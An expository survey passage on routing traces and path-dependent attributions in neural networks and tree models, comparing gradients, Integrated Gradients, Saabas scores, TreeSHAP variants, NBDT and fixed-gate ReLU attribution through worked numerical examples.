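# Routing traces and path-dependent attributions as explanations of neural network decisions

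## What a forward pass records and when a record explains a decision

A routing trace records which parts of a neural network an input went through on its way to an output, and how much weight each part had. A path-dependent attribution also splits credit for the output among the features of the input (such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence) along the route that the trace records. Researchers use both to explain single decisions, such as why a classifier labeled a photograph "fireboat". Both come from the computation that produced the decision, whereas the more common post hoc saliency methods are separate procedures that researchers run on a finished model to score the input features afterward.

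### The parts of a network

A neural network is a chain of layers. In the standard description, which Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, also use, a layer takes a list of numbers $x_i$, forms weighted sums of them, and puts each sum through a simple nonlinear function $f$:

$$z_j = \sum_i w_{ji}\,x_i + b_j, \qquad a_j = f(z_j)$$

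The weights $w$ and the constants $b$, called biases, stay fixed after training. The results $a_j$, called activations, vary with the input and feed the next layer. A very common choice of $f$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as $\max(z, 0)$. It leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so it acts as a gate that is open or shut depending on the input. Other gates take values in between and scale the signal. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output, with all the intermediate values it produces.

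Some networks have much larger switches. A mixture-of-experts layer, in the form that Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, introduced for language models, contains many small networks called experts and a router that scores them afresh for each input. The output of the layer is

$$y = \sum_{i\ \text{chosen}} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $g_i(x)$ is its weight. To find the weights, the router multiplies the input by a matrix, which gives one score per expert, and keeps the $k$ highest scores. It then applies a softmax: it exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so that the weights are positive and sum to one. The computer never runs the other experts. That saving is the reason for the design, since it let Shazeer and colleagues build models with up to 137 billion parameters while running only a handful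 of experts at each position in a text.

In an invented example used again below, a router gives four experts, A to D, scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 and keeps the top two. A softmax over those two scores gives A a weight of 0.731 and B 0.269. If A outputs 3 and B outputs −1, their weighted contributions are 2.19 and −0.27, and the layer outputs 1.92.

### What comes free and what costs extra

Every number in that example already exists when the output appears, so saving the scores, the choice of experts, their weights and their outputs takes storage but no further computation. The same is true of recording whether each ReLU is open or shut. *Beyond the Trace* (2026) uses routing records saved during generation to identify what stage a language model has reached in a long chain of reasoning, without another forward pass. Interpreting the records does require a regression model, fitted beforehand,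 to translate them into readable quantities.

A forward pass doesn't record what would have happened otherwise. Experts C and D never ran, so their outputs are unknown. The pass also doesn't compute derivatives, which measure how much the output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. Computing them requires a backward pass, which works from the output back to the input and multiplies the slopes of successive steps.

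Derivatives are the raw material of the oldest saliency method still in wide use. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, reasoned that close to a given image a network's score $S$ for a class is roughly a linear function of the pixels, and that the derivatives are the weights of this function. Their score for a feature is the size of the derivative:

$$\left|\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

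One backward pass gives the scores for a whole image. They measure sensitivity, though, which can differ a good deal from contribution. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with a formula for the future value of two investments, $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The derivative ranks the second investment far above the first. But someone who puts 1,000 into the first and 10 into the second will get 1,050 from the first and 100 from the second. Multiplying by the input gives this other ranking:

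$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}$$

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, describe input times gradient as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the feature were set to zero. The estimate uses only the slope at the current input, so it is zero wherever the slope is zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show why this is a problem using a network with one input and one ReLU, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. It outputs 0 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 2$, so the input accounts for the whole change. At $x = 2$, however, the ReLU is inactive and the function is flat, so the gradient and input times gradient are both zero.

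Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the slope over a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input. The baseline is an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image:

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the one-ReLU network, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average slope is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full change. In general the scores sum to $S(x) - S(x')$, a property called completeness. The method takes 20 to 300 gradient computations per explanation, and someone has to choose the baseline. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post that recommends the method for studying the inside of networks, acknowledges that it has no principled way to choose one, and a commenter on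 the post doubts that completeness is worth having.

Three other post hoc methods are common points of comparison. Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses gradients to weight the feature maps of an image network's last convolutional layer, then sums them into a coarse heat map. LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, *Why Should I Trust You?*, 2016) fits a simple second model to the original model's outputs on altered copies of the input. SHAP (Lundberg and Lee, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, 2017) credits each feature with the change it makes to the expected prediction, averaged over the orders in which the features could become known (the Shapley value of game theory).

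### Two meanings of "path"

The word "path" has two easily confused meanings in this literature. In work on routing, it means a route through the model, made up of the gates that were open and the experts that ran for one input. In Integrated Gradients, it means a line between two inputs. Each point on that line is itself an input, with its own forward pass and possibly its own set of open gates. The name "path methods", which Sundararajan and colleagues give to the wider family that includes Integrated Gradients, does not refer to routing.

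Ancona and colleagues use the word both ways. They write the gradient as a sum over all the routes that link an input feature to the output, where each route contributes the product of its weights and the slopes of its nonlinear functions. The slope of a ReLU is 1 when it is open and 0 when it is shut, so the gradient of a plain ReLU network is the sum of the weight products along the open routes. Anyone who has saved the gate states can compute it from them and the weights alone. The gradient, the most familiar post hoc score, is therefore already an attribution along the recorded route. Like other such attributions, it gives an input no credit for setting the gates. In the one-ReLU network with the gate held shut, the output is the constant 1 and the input gets no credit, even though it shut the gate.

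The boundary between built-in and post hoc explanations is blurrier than the names suggest. *DePass* (2025) describes a method for ordinary language models that holds the recorded attention scores and activations fixed, then pushes separate pieces of the input's representation forward through the network. This is path-dependent attribution on a model that was not built for it. In their survey *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, Fan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) classify the search for important routing paths as post hoc analysis because analysts do it after the model is trained.

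A deeper difference is that a routing trace describes a network's inner workings, while Integrated Gradients cannot distinguish two networks that differ only internally. It meets a requirement set by Sundararajan and colleagues that any two networks with the same output for every possible input must receive the same scores, however differently they are built.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge relies on grounds the model never used, and Jacovi and Goldberg think this may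 be the worst outcome.

Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with its help, since sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, yet the highlights would show nothing about how the model reached its answers. They conclude that neither human ratings nor users' success at a task can measure faithfulness. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, accordingly treats utility, the help an explanation gives to a user, as a third quality.

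Definitions of faithfulness differ on what an explanation should reflect, and the difference matters for routing traces. Jacovi and Goldberg refer to the model's reasoning process, while Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, refer to its behaviour for a particular input. The 2026 paper also proves that three common measures of faithfulness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Jacovi and Goldberg identify an assumption in the literature that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under that assumption, a method is unfaithful if it explains identically behaving models differently. Routing traces would therefore be unfaithful, because a plain network that copies a mixture-of-experts model perfectly has no expert choices to record. That conclusion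 seems wrong for a record of how one particular model reached its answer, and Jacovi and Goldberg leave the merits of the assumption open.

They argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. An explanation approximates the model and loses information, so it will be wrong for some inputs, and a critic can always find one. The practical question is how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

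### Exactness, effect and meaning

Someone who calls a routing trace faithful may mean that the record is exact, that the recorded item affects the output, or that a person can say what the item represents. Evidence for one claim is rarely evidence for the others.

Contributions that sum exactly may still account for only part of a decision, so it matters which quantity they sum to. In the example with four experts, the contributions 2.19 and −0.27 sum exactly to the layer's output of 1.92. In *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, Javat and Kazakov (2026) built language models with a small running memory that only the routers can read, and logged what each layer added to it. The logged additions sum exactly to the memory's share of any later routing margin, the difference between a router's scores for two experts. But the routers also read the model's ordinary internal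 signal, which the log does not cover, and Javat and Kazakov call the log "not a complete causal explanation of routing".

Measuring an expert's effect requires an intervention, which means changing something and rerunning the model. Suppose an experimenter bars the router in the example from choosing expert A. The router now selects B and C, with weights of 0.731 and 0.269. If C outputs 10, the layer outputs 1.96. In the trace, A's contribution was 2.19, more than the layer's entire output, yet removing A changes the output by 0.04. Nobody could have predicted this from the trace, because C never ran. If the experimenter had deleted A's term and frozen everything else, the layer's output would have fallen by exactly 2.19. An exact contribution is therefore the effect of removing an expert while the routing is held fixed.

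The same gap appears in trained models. Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, studied a small language model in which each layer mixes the outputs of earlier stages using weights readable from the forward pass. One source carried about 9% of the routing weight. When Javadov removed it and rescaled the rest, accuracy on a four-choice retrieval task went from 0.540 to 0.545, which is no detectable effect. Removing the source that holds the initial representation of the words, which had roughly a fifth of the weight, lowered accuracy to 0.235. Javadov cautions that a source whose removal has no detectable effect may still carry information that other sources can also supply.

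The meaning of a recorded item is what a person can truthfully say about it, for example that a certain expert handles dates. Shazeer and colleagues observed experts specialising by syntax and semantics, but their training procedure also penalises uneven use of the experts, so the router may send an input to an expert partly to balance the load. According to *RouterInterp* (2026), routers are usually linear maps and routing depends on several features of the input at once, which makes a one-word name for an expert suspect. Javat and Kazakov don't name experts, since their log doesn't require an expert to stand for anything. A log can correctly record an expert that is decisive for the output even if nobody can say what that expert does.

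### What building the explanation in might secure

Advocates of built-in explanations argue that an explanation taken from the model's own computation cannot diverge from it as a separate approximation can. Cynthia Rudin made a similar argument in 2018 for models that are interpretable by design. Jacovi and Goldberg answer that inherent interpretability is "a claim until proven otherwise" and should be held to the same tests as any post hoc method. Their example is attention, the mechanism by which a language model weights the words in its context. Researchers had treated attention weights as inherently interpretable until several studies in 2019 cast doubt on their faithfulness.

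Newer designs aim to provide more than a correct log. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) presents an image classifier whose internal concepts have contributions to the class score that can be traced from any layer, and reports that users find these concepts more interpretable than those of earlier methods. A designer can guarantee exact tracing through the architecture, but the evidence for interpretability comes from a user study, and either property could hold without the other. For every kind of built-in explanation, it remains an open question whether building the explanation in also secures effect and meaning, or whether both must be tested by experiment, as they are for post hoc methods.

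## Decision trees and the attributions read from their paths

A decision tree is the simplest model that routes its inputs. At each node, the tree compares a feature of the input with a threshold and sends the input left or right, until the input reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. The path from the root to the leaf is the whole computation, so a routing trace of a tree is complete. If the tree is small, the trace can also be read as a reason. For example, a bank's model might reject a loan application because the applicant's income was below a certain sum and the applicant had missed a payment.

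Most trees in use belong to an ensemble, such as a random forest, which averages or adds the outputs of many trees. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) write in *Explainable AI for Trees* that just reporting the decision path is unhelpful for such models. Researchers therefore turn the paths into one score per feature, which is easy to add across trees.

### Crediting each split with the change in the mean

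Ando Saabas, in the blog post *Why model interpretation?*, proposed the most direct way to do this. Every node has a mean, which is the average outcome of the training rows that reached it. As an input moves down the tree, the mean changes at each split, and Saabas credits the change to the feature that the split tests. If $m_0$ is the mean at the root and $m_K$ the value at the leaf, then

$$f(x) = m_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} (m_k - m_{k-1})$$

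The intermediate means cancel, so the scores sum to the prediction minus the overall mean. For a random forest, the scores are averaged over the trees. *Interpreting random forest classification models using a feature contribution method* (2013) also describes each variable's contribution to individual predictions.

Suppose that a training set has 100 rows and two features that are each 0 or 1. The features usually agree:

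| | $x_2 = 0$ | $x_2 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 0$ | 45 rows | 5 rows |
| $x_1 = 1$ | 5 rows | 45 rows |

The outcome is 100 if both features are 1, and 0 otherwise. The overall mean is 45. The tree splits on $x_1$ first. It outputs 0 if $x_1$ is 0 and tests $x_2$ otherwise. Of the 50 rows with $x_1 = 1$, 45 have the outcome 100, so the mean at that node is 90. For the input (1, 1), the mean rises from 45 to 90 after the split on $x_1$ and to 100 after the split on $x_2$, so the Saabas scores are 45 for $x_1$ and 10 for $x_2$.

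Yet changing either feature to 0 lowers the output from 100 to 0. The scores differ because the tree tests $x_1$ first, and once $x_1$ is known to be 1, $x_2$ is very likely to be 1 too.

The scores also depend on the means of 45 and 90, which summarize the training data and aren't used in the forward pass. To make the prediction, a computer compares two values with thresholds and reads off the leaf, and the path records these steps exactly. If each cell of the table had 25 rows, the same tree would send (1, 1) down the same path to the same output, but the Saabas scores would be 25 and 50.

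A reader of Saabas's blog was puzzled that the number of rooms contributed −96 to the predicted price of one house and −44 to that of another, though the houses differed only in living area. Saabas replied that a different value at the root can send an input into a branch that uses other features, which may change all the contributions.

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, raised a more serious objection. They showed that the Saabas method is inconsistent, by which they mean that it can lower a feature's score when the model comes to rely on the feature more. In their example, model A outputs a risk of 80 for a patient with both fever and a cough and 0 for anyone else, and splits on fever first. Model B outputs the same risk plus 10 whenever the patient has a cough, and splits on cough first. All four combinations of symptoms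 are equally common. For a patient with both symptoms, the Saabas score for cough is 40 in model A but only 25 in model B, although model B depends more on cough.

The SHAP software library still offers Saabas's method as a fast approximation, but its documentation warns that the method puts too much weight on lower splits. This is true of model A, where fever gets 20 and cough gets 40. In the example with 100 rows, the upper split gets more weight because the features are correlated. The order of the splits affects the attributions in both cases, but the direction of the bias depends on the data.

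### Shapley values and the two versions of TreeSHAP

The remedy that Lundberg and colleagues proposed is the Shapley value, the average over feature orders on which SHAP is based. Let $v(S)$ be the expected output when only the features in the set $S$ are known, and let $M$ be the number of features. The score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

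With two features there are only two orders, so the score of $x_1$ is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big]$$

For a given $v$, these are the only scores that sum to the right total, are consistent, and give nothing to a feature that never changes $v$. But the theorem doesn't determine $v$. A tree can't run with a feature missing, so someone has to define its output when only $x_2$ is known. The two versions of TreeSHAP, Lundberg and colleagues' algorithm for trees, define this output differently.

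The path-dependent version follows the input at any split on a known feature. At a split on an unknown feature it goes down both branches and averages the results, weighted by how many training rows took each branch. In the example, $v(\varnothing)$ is 45, $v(\{1\})$ is 90 and $v(\{1,2\})$ is 100. To find $v(\{2\})$, the algorithm starts at the root, where $x_1$ is unknown. Half of the rows went to the branch that outputs 0. The other half went to the branch that tests $x_2$, which is 1 and leads to 100. The average is 50. The scores are therefore

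$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(90-45) + \tfrac12(100-50) = 47.5, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(50-45) + \tfrac12(100-90) = 7.5$$

The interventional version fills in the unknown features with values from background rows, runs the tree on each completed input, and averages the outputs. With $x_1$ fixed at 1 and $x_2$ taken from the 100 rows in turn, half the outputs are 100, so $v(\{1\})$ is 50. By symmetry $v(\{2\})$ is also 50, and each feature scores 27.5.

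A tree that splits on $x_2$ first would compute exactly the same function. The scores for the input (1, 1), with $x_1$ listed first, compare as follows:

| Method | Tree splits on $x_1$ first | Tree splits on $x_2$ first |
|---|---|---|
| Saabas | 45, 10 | 10, 45 |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | 47.5, 7.5 | 7.5, 47.5 |
| Interventional TreeSHAP | 27.5, 27.5 | 27.5, 27.5 |

With path-dependent TreeSHAP, the tree's layout still affects the attributions through $v$, even though averaging over orders was meant to remove its influence. Of the rows with $x_2 = 1$, 90% have the outcome 100, so the true conditional mean is 90, but the algorithm returns 50. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) calls this the path dependency problem. The algorithm assumes that the features it splits on are independent of the others. With the true conditional means, both features would again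 score 27.5.

Lundberg and colleagues wrote in 2019 that their method assigns credit to features regardless of their depth in the tree. They illustrated this with functions like the one above, in which every feature must be 1, but their features were independent, and in that case the two versions of TreeSHAP agree. The scores of 47.5 and 7.5 show that the claim fails for the path-dependent version when features are correlated, as they usually are in real data.

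TreeSHAP became popular partly because it is fast. Computing Shapley values directly takes time that grows exponentially with the number of features. TreeSHAP's path-dependent algorithm takes time proportional to $TLD^2$, for $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves and depth $D$. Lundberg and colleagues reported in 2018 that it explained a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 features, in 0.08 seconds.

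They also asked 34 people to divide the credit in model A, where fever and cough together raise the risk from an average of 20 to 80. The most common answer was an equal split, which matches the Shapley values. Fewer people gave more credit to fever, and fewer still gave more to cough, as Saabas's method does. The result suggests that people find equal credit plausible, but it isn't evidence about which value function is faithful to a tree.

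### Function or computation

Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, treat the dependence on a tree's layout as a defect. They constructed two trees that compute the same function and score almost equally on standard training criteria, so training could produce either. For at least 27% of the data, the feature that path-dependent TreeSHAP ranks highest differs between the two trees. Interventional Shapley values are the same for both. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) gives two equivalent trees for which a feature's path-dependent score is positive in one and negative in the other.

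Both results violate Sundararajan and colleagues' requirement that models with identical outputs receive identical scores. Filom and colleagues point out that US lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. An applicant would get the same decision from either tree, and the same changes to the application would reverse it. It seems arbitrary for the stated main reason to depend on which tree the lender trained.

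The argument for path-dependent attributions starts from what Saabas calls the "operational" definition of a prediction. The usual definition of a tree gives only the output for each region of the input space and ignores the sequence of decisions that leads there. That sequence can matter, because the tree that splits on $x_1$ first does not use $x_2$ when $x_1$ is 0. If $x_2$ were an expensive medical test, a hospital would want an explanation that distinguished the two equivalent trees.

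This supports the path itself better than it supports the scores. The path-dependent $v(\{2\})$ of 50 includes a branch that the input never took, weighted by training counts that play no part in the prediction. "Path-dependent" in the algorithm's name therefore means that the scores depend on the tree's paths in general, not that they follow one input's route. Saabas's scores do follow that route, but they are computed from training means. The list of comparisons is a better record of the computation than either set of scores, and interventional scores are a better choice for explaining the function.

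Interventional scores also have drawbacks. They require background data, for which the SHAP documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 rows, and they rely on unusual inputs. In the example, half of the completed inputs used for $v(\{1\})$ are (1, 0), a combination found in only 5% of the real rows.

The disagreement may shrink in large ensembles. A forest that averages the two trees above would give each feature 27.5 under all three methods. Lundberg and colleagues proved that Saabas's scores equal SHAP values in an infinite ensemble of random, fully grown trees on binary features, though they note that real ensembles meet none of these conditions.

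Users often get whichever version their software selects by default. SHAP uses the interventional version if the user supplies background data and the path-dependent version otherwise, and the shapiq library uses the path-dependent version by default. A user who supplies only a model will therefore get scores that depend on the model's layout.

### Trees on top of neural networks

Ordinary decision trees work well on tables, where each column has a meaning, and badly on images. Researchers have tried many combinations of trees and neural networks to get around this limitation, and *A Survey of Neural Trees* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2022) reviews them. In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) used a trained network to train a tree, arguing that a hierarchy of decisions would be easier to explain. Their tree generalised better than one trained directly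 on the data.

Each node in a soft tree sends an input down both branches, with a probability for each. This makes the tree trainable by gradients, but every input goes down every path. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán argue in *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees* that this makes a soft tree a black box. Replacing the probabilities with yes-or-no decisions gives each input a single path, but they say this lowers accuracy considerably.

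Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2021), in *NBDT*, kept most of the network and replaced only its last layer. In an ordinary image classifier, that layer has one vector of weights per class and picks the class whose vector best matches the features computed by the earlier layers. Wan and colleagues repeatedly merged the most similar class vectors, which produced a tree with the classes as leaves. Each inner node has the average of the vectors below it. At every node, a softmax over the matches with the children gives a probability for each branch. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of the class at its end:

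$$p(k) = \prod_{i \in \text{path to } k} p(\text{next node} \mid i)$$

In hard inference, the input goes to the more probable child at each node. In soft inference, the model computes $p(k)$ for every class and picks the highest. The preprint version, *NBDT* (2020), compares the two on a network called WideResNet, for datasets with 10, 100 and 200 classes:

| Dataset | Original network | Hard inference | Soft inference |
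|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 97.62% | 97.55% | 97.55% |
| CIFAR100 | 82.09% | 82.21% | 82.97% |
| TinyImageNet | 67.65% | 64.39% | 67.72% |

On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the published version reports 76.60% accuracy for a tree based on EfficientNet and 77.23% for the network itself, so the tree loses almost no accuracy if it uses soft inference.

That condition weakens the explanation. Soft inference can recover from a mistake near the root because a confident decision further down outweighs it. The path shown to the user then leads to the winning class but may include a branch that was less probable at its node. Only hard inference reaches its answer through a sequence of choices, and it lowers accuracy on TinyImageNet by more than three points.

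The tree also differs from the original network. Wan and colleagues train the network further with a loss that rewards correct decisions at the tree's inner nodes. Without this step, the tree built from a smaller network scored 45.51% on TinyImageNet under soft inference, while that network scored 64.13%. The path therefore explains the retrained model but little about the original network.

Wan and colleagues ran three surveys to compare the paths with saliency maps. In one, participants saw explanations for three images and had to choose the one the model had misclassified. They chose correctly in 237 of 600 responses when shown the tree's decisions and in 87 of 600 when shown saliency maps. Guessing would give about 200 correct responses, so the tree's advantage over chance was small. Wan and colleagues explain that about 37% of the tree's errors occur at the last decision, which they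 hid from participants because it would have given away the prediction.

In another survey, people classified very blurry images with the help of two conflicting predictions, one from the tree, explained by a path, and the other from an ordinary network, explained by a saliency map. Each model was right on 30% of the images. People agreed with the tree in 312 of 600 responses and with the ordinary network in 167. In the last survey, 65.9% of the 374 people who chose between the explanations preferred the tree's, rising to 73.5% for images that both models had misclassified. Wan and colleagues present these results as evidence of improved trust. Since the preference didn't follow accuracy, the results are better evidence that paths are persuasive than that paths are faithful.

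Wan and colleagues name the tree's nodes with WordNet, a database of nouns, choosing the most specific category that covers all the classes below each node. They then test the names on new classes. A node named "Animal or Vehicle" sent 80 to 95% of unfamiliar animals and vehicles to the correct side. However, the model also put 88% of seashore pictures on the vehicle side, apparently because of the water. A less accurate network produced a tree that grouped frogs and cats with airplanes. In their article *Making decision trees accurate again* (2020), they add that they could name only some of the nodes in the ImageNet tree.

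The main objection is that almost all of the computation happens before the tree begins. Wan and colleagues show two pictures of water birds that have nearly identical saliency maps, although the model labels them as different species of grebe, and conclude that saliency maps fail to explain the decision. A tree could show that the model had low confidence at the node separating the two species, but not which part of the plumage made the difference, because the tree doesn't explain the features it receives.

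Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán get somewhat further with a hard tree that uses few features at each node. They trained it on the 400 outputs of the last convolutional layer of a small network that classifies pictures of clothing. The tree has 12 leaves and a test error of 11.7%, about one percentage point higher than the network's. One node separates sneakers from bags using 32 of the 400 features, which they could trace to the area of the image where a bag has a corner and a shoe has a gap. When they drew the missing corner on a bag that both models had mistaken for a shoe, both classified it correctly. The evidence that the corner affects the classification comes from this intervention rather than from the path alone. They still say that the precise meaning of a neural feature is difficult to understand.

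### Rewriting a whole network as a tree

Turning the entire network into a decision tree leaves no unexplained computation before the tree. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that this is possible for every feedforward ReLU network. Each node tests whether one ReLU is active, so a path corresponds to one pattern of active and inactive ReLUs. Each leaf holds the linear function that the network computes for inputs with that pattern.

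The resulting tree is exact but far too large to read. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) turns a network with $n$ neurons into a tree of depth $n$, which can have up to $2^n$ leaves. For 100 neurons that is about $10^{30}$ leaves, although many of the activation patterns may never occur. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) presents the same ratio as an advantage of networks, since a few neurons can represent an enormous tree.

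Reading only the path that one input takes doesn't help much either. The path has one test per neuron, and each test compares a weighted sum of up to all the input features with a threshold, so it gives the same information as the record of open and shut gates. The conversion is more useful for very small networks that control machines. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) finds that it can significantly shorten the time a computer needs to verify their behaviour.

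## Attribution with the gates held fixed

Researchers can find the linear function at one leaf of such a tree without building the rest of it. Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*, do this with a method called Re3, which runs the network on one input, records which ReLUs are open, deletes the shut neurons from the weight matrices and multiplies what remains. The result accounts exactly for the output, but only if every gate stays as it was.

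### From a gate pattern to a linear function

For a whole layer, the gate states (1 for an open ReLU, 0 for a shut one) form the diagonal of a matrix $S$. A network with two hidden layers therefore computes

$$h_1 = S_1(W_1x + b_1), \qquad h_2 = S_2(W_2h_1 + b_2), \qquad f(x) = W_3h_2 + b_3$$

Substituting each line into the next gives a single linear function plus a constant:

$$f(x) = Ax + D, \qquad A = W_3S_2W_2S_1W_1$$

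$$D = b_3 + W_3S_2b_2 + W_3S_2W_2S_1b_1$$

The matrices $S_1$ and $S_2$ depend on the input, but they change only where some neuron's sum reaches zero. Within a region where they stay the same, called a linear region, $A$ is the gradient. For a single output, feature $i$ contributes $A_ix_i$, which is input times gradient, and the contributions sum to the output minus the bias term $D$. Without biases, $D$ is zero and the contributions sum to the output itself. The output then equals an input-dependent matrix times the input, a property researchers call dynamic linearity.

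A small network from Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*, shows how to read such scores and how they can mislead:

$$f(x_1,x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 4) + 2\big) - 1$$

At the input (1, 4) the two inner sums are 3 and 1, the outer sum is 4, and the output is 3. All three ReLUs are open, so in this region the network computes $-2x_1 + 5$. The contributions are −2 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, and the bias term of 5 is not attributed to either feature.

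$x_2$ gets zero because raising it increases the output through the first inner neuron and decreases it equally through the second. Lim and colleagues argue that a linear function for the whole region mixes opposing contributions in this way, and they prefer to explain a prediction by selecting a path that supports it. The path through the first inner neuron gives −1 to $x_1$ and 4 to $x_2$. This explanation is easier to read, but it leaves out the second inner neuron, which was also open.

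Changing $x_2$ can still affect the output despite the zero. Lowering $x_2$ from 4 to 0 shuts both inner neurons, and the output falls from 3 to 1.

### How far a linear region reaches

Barua and colleagues promise exact answers to what-if questions, since a developer can change a feature in the formula $Ax + D$ and read off the new output. The answer is exact only if the changed input stays in the same region. To check this, they estimate the distance to the nearest boundary by dividing each neuron's sum $z_j$ by the length of its weight vector, and taking the smallest result:

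$$\rho(x) = \min_j \frac{|z_j|}{\lVert w_j\rVert}$$

In the network above, the second inner neuron has a sum of 1 and weights (1, 1), so the boundary is 0.71 away. But for neurons beyond the first hidden layer, the formula gives the distance in the previous layer's activations, not in the input, so the published distances for deeper networks are approximate.

What-if answers also hold exactly only for small changes to the input. On the Iris dataset, which describes flowers by four measurements, Barua and colleagues tested networks of at most 28 hidden neurons, with the measurements rescaled to standard deviations. They estimated that a change of 0.5 would leave 26.7% of the test flowers in their original region in a network with one hidden layer, and 6.7% in a network with three. However, a ReLU network's output is continuous and only its slope changes at a boundary, so a what-if answer gets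 worse gradually after the input leaves the region.

A region also makes a poor general rule. On a dataset of spam emails, the test emails fell into 507 regions of the three-layer network, and 235 of these contained no training email. For networks that read the raw pixels of handwritten digits, almost every image was the only one in its region.

To compare Re3 with post hoc methods, Barua and colleagues explained 15 inputs per dataset 50 times with different random seeds. Re3 ranked the features identically each time, while the average rank correlation between runs on the spam data was 0.09 for LIME and 0.51 for SHAP. Repeatability is useful, but Re3 has no random step, so its rankings could not have varied. A method that always ranked the features in the order they are listed would score just as well. Re3 also uses the derivative of the softmax to convert contributions to a class score into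 contributions to a probability. The softmax isn't linear, so the converted contributions are approximate, although the article presents both sets as exact.

### The missing gate term

Larger gates make the cost of holding them fixed easier to see. For a mixture-of-experts layer, $f(x) = \sum_i g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$, the product rule gives a gradient with two terms:

$$\nabla f(x) = \sum_i g_i(x)\,\nabla E_i(x) + \sum_i E_i(x)\,\nabla g_i(x)$$

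The first term describes how the experts respond to the input, and the second describes how the gates respond. Attribution with fixed gates keeps the first term and drops the second.

A model that outputs $2x_2$ if $x_1$ is positive and $-x_2$ otherwise gives 6 at (1, 3). With the branch held fixed, the contributions are 0 for $x_1$ and 6 for $x_2$, which sum to the output. But changing $x_1$ to −1 switches the model to the other branch and lowers the output by 9, to −3, even though the contribution of $x_1$ was 0.

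The ordinary gradient doesn't help here, because a hard switch has a slope of zero everywhere except at the switching point, where its slope is undefined. Integrated Gradients can fail too. On a straight line from the baseline (−1, 0) to (1, 3), it attributes 0 to $x_1$ and 1.5 to $x_2$, although the output rises by 6. The missing 4.5 is the jump at the switch. The completeness property of Integrated Gradients requires a continuous function, and a model with hard routing, unlike a ReLU network, generally isn't continuous.

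With a soft gate, the dropped term shows up in the gradient. Let $g = \sigma(x_1)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, and blend the two branches:

$$y = g \cdot 2x_2 + (1-g)(-x_2) = x_2(3g - 1)$$

At (1, 3) the gate is 0.731 and the output is 3.58. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $3x_2\,g(1-g)$, or 1.77, but fixing the gate makes it 0. Three methods give the following scores:

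| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient, gate fixed | 0 | 3.58 | 3.58 |
| Input times gradient, gate free | 1.77 | 3.58 | 5.35 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 1.00 | 2.58 | 3.58 |

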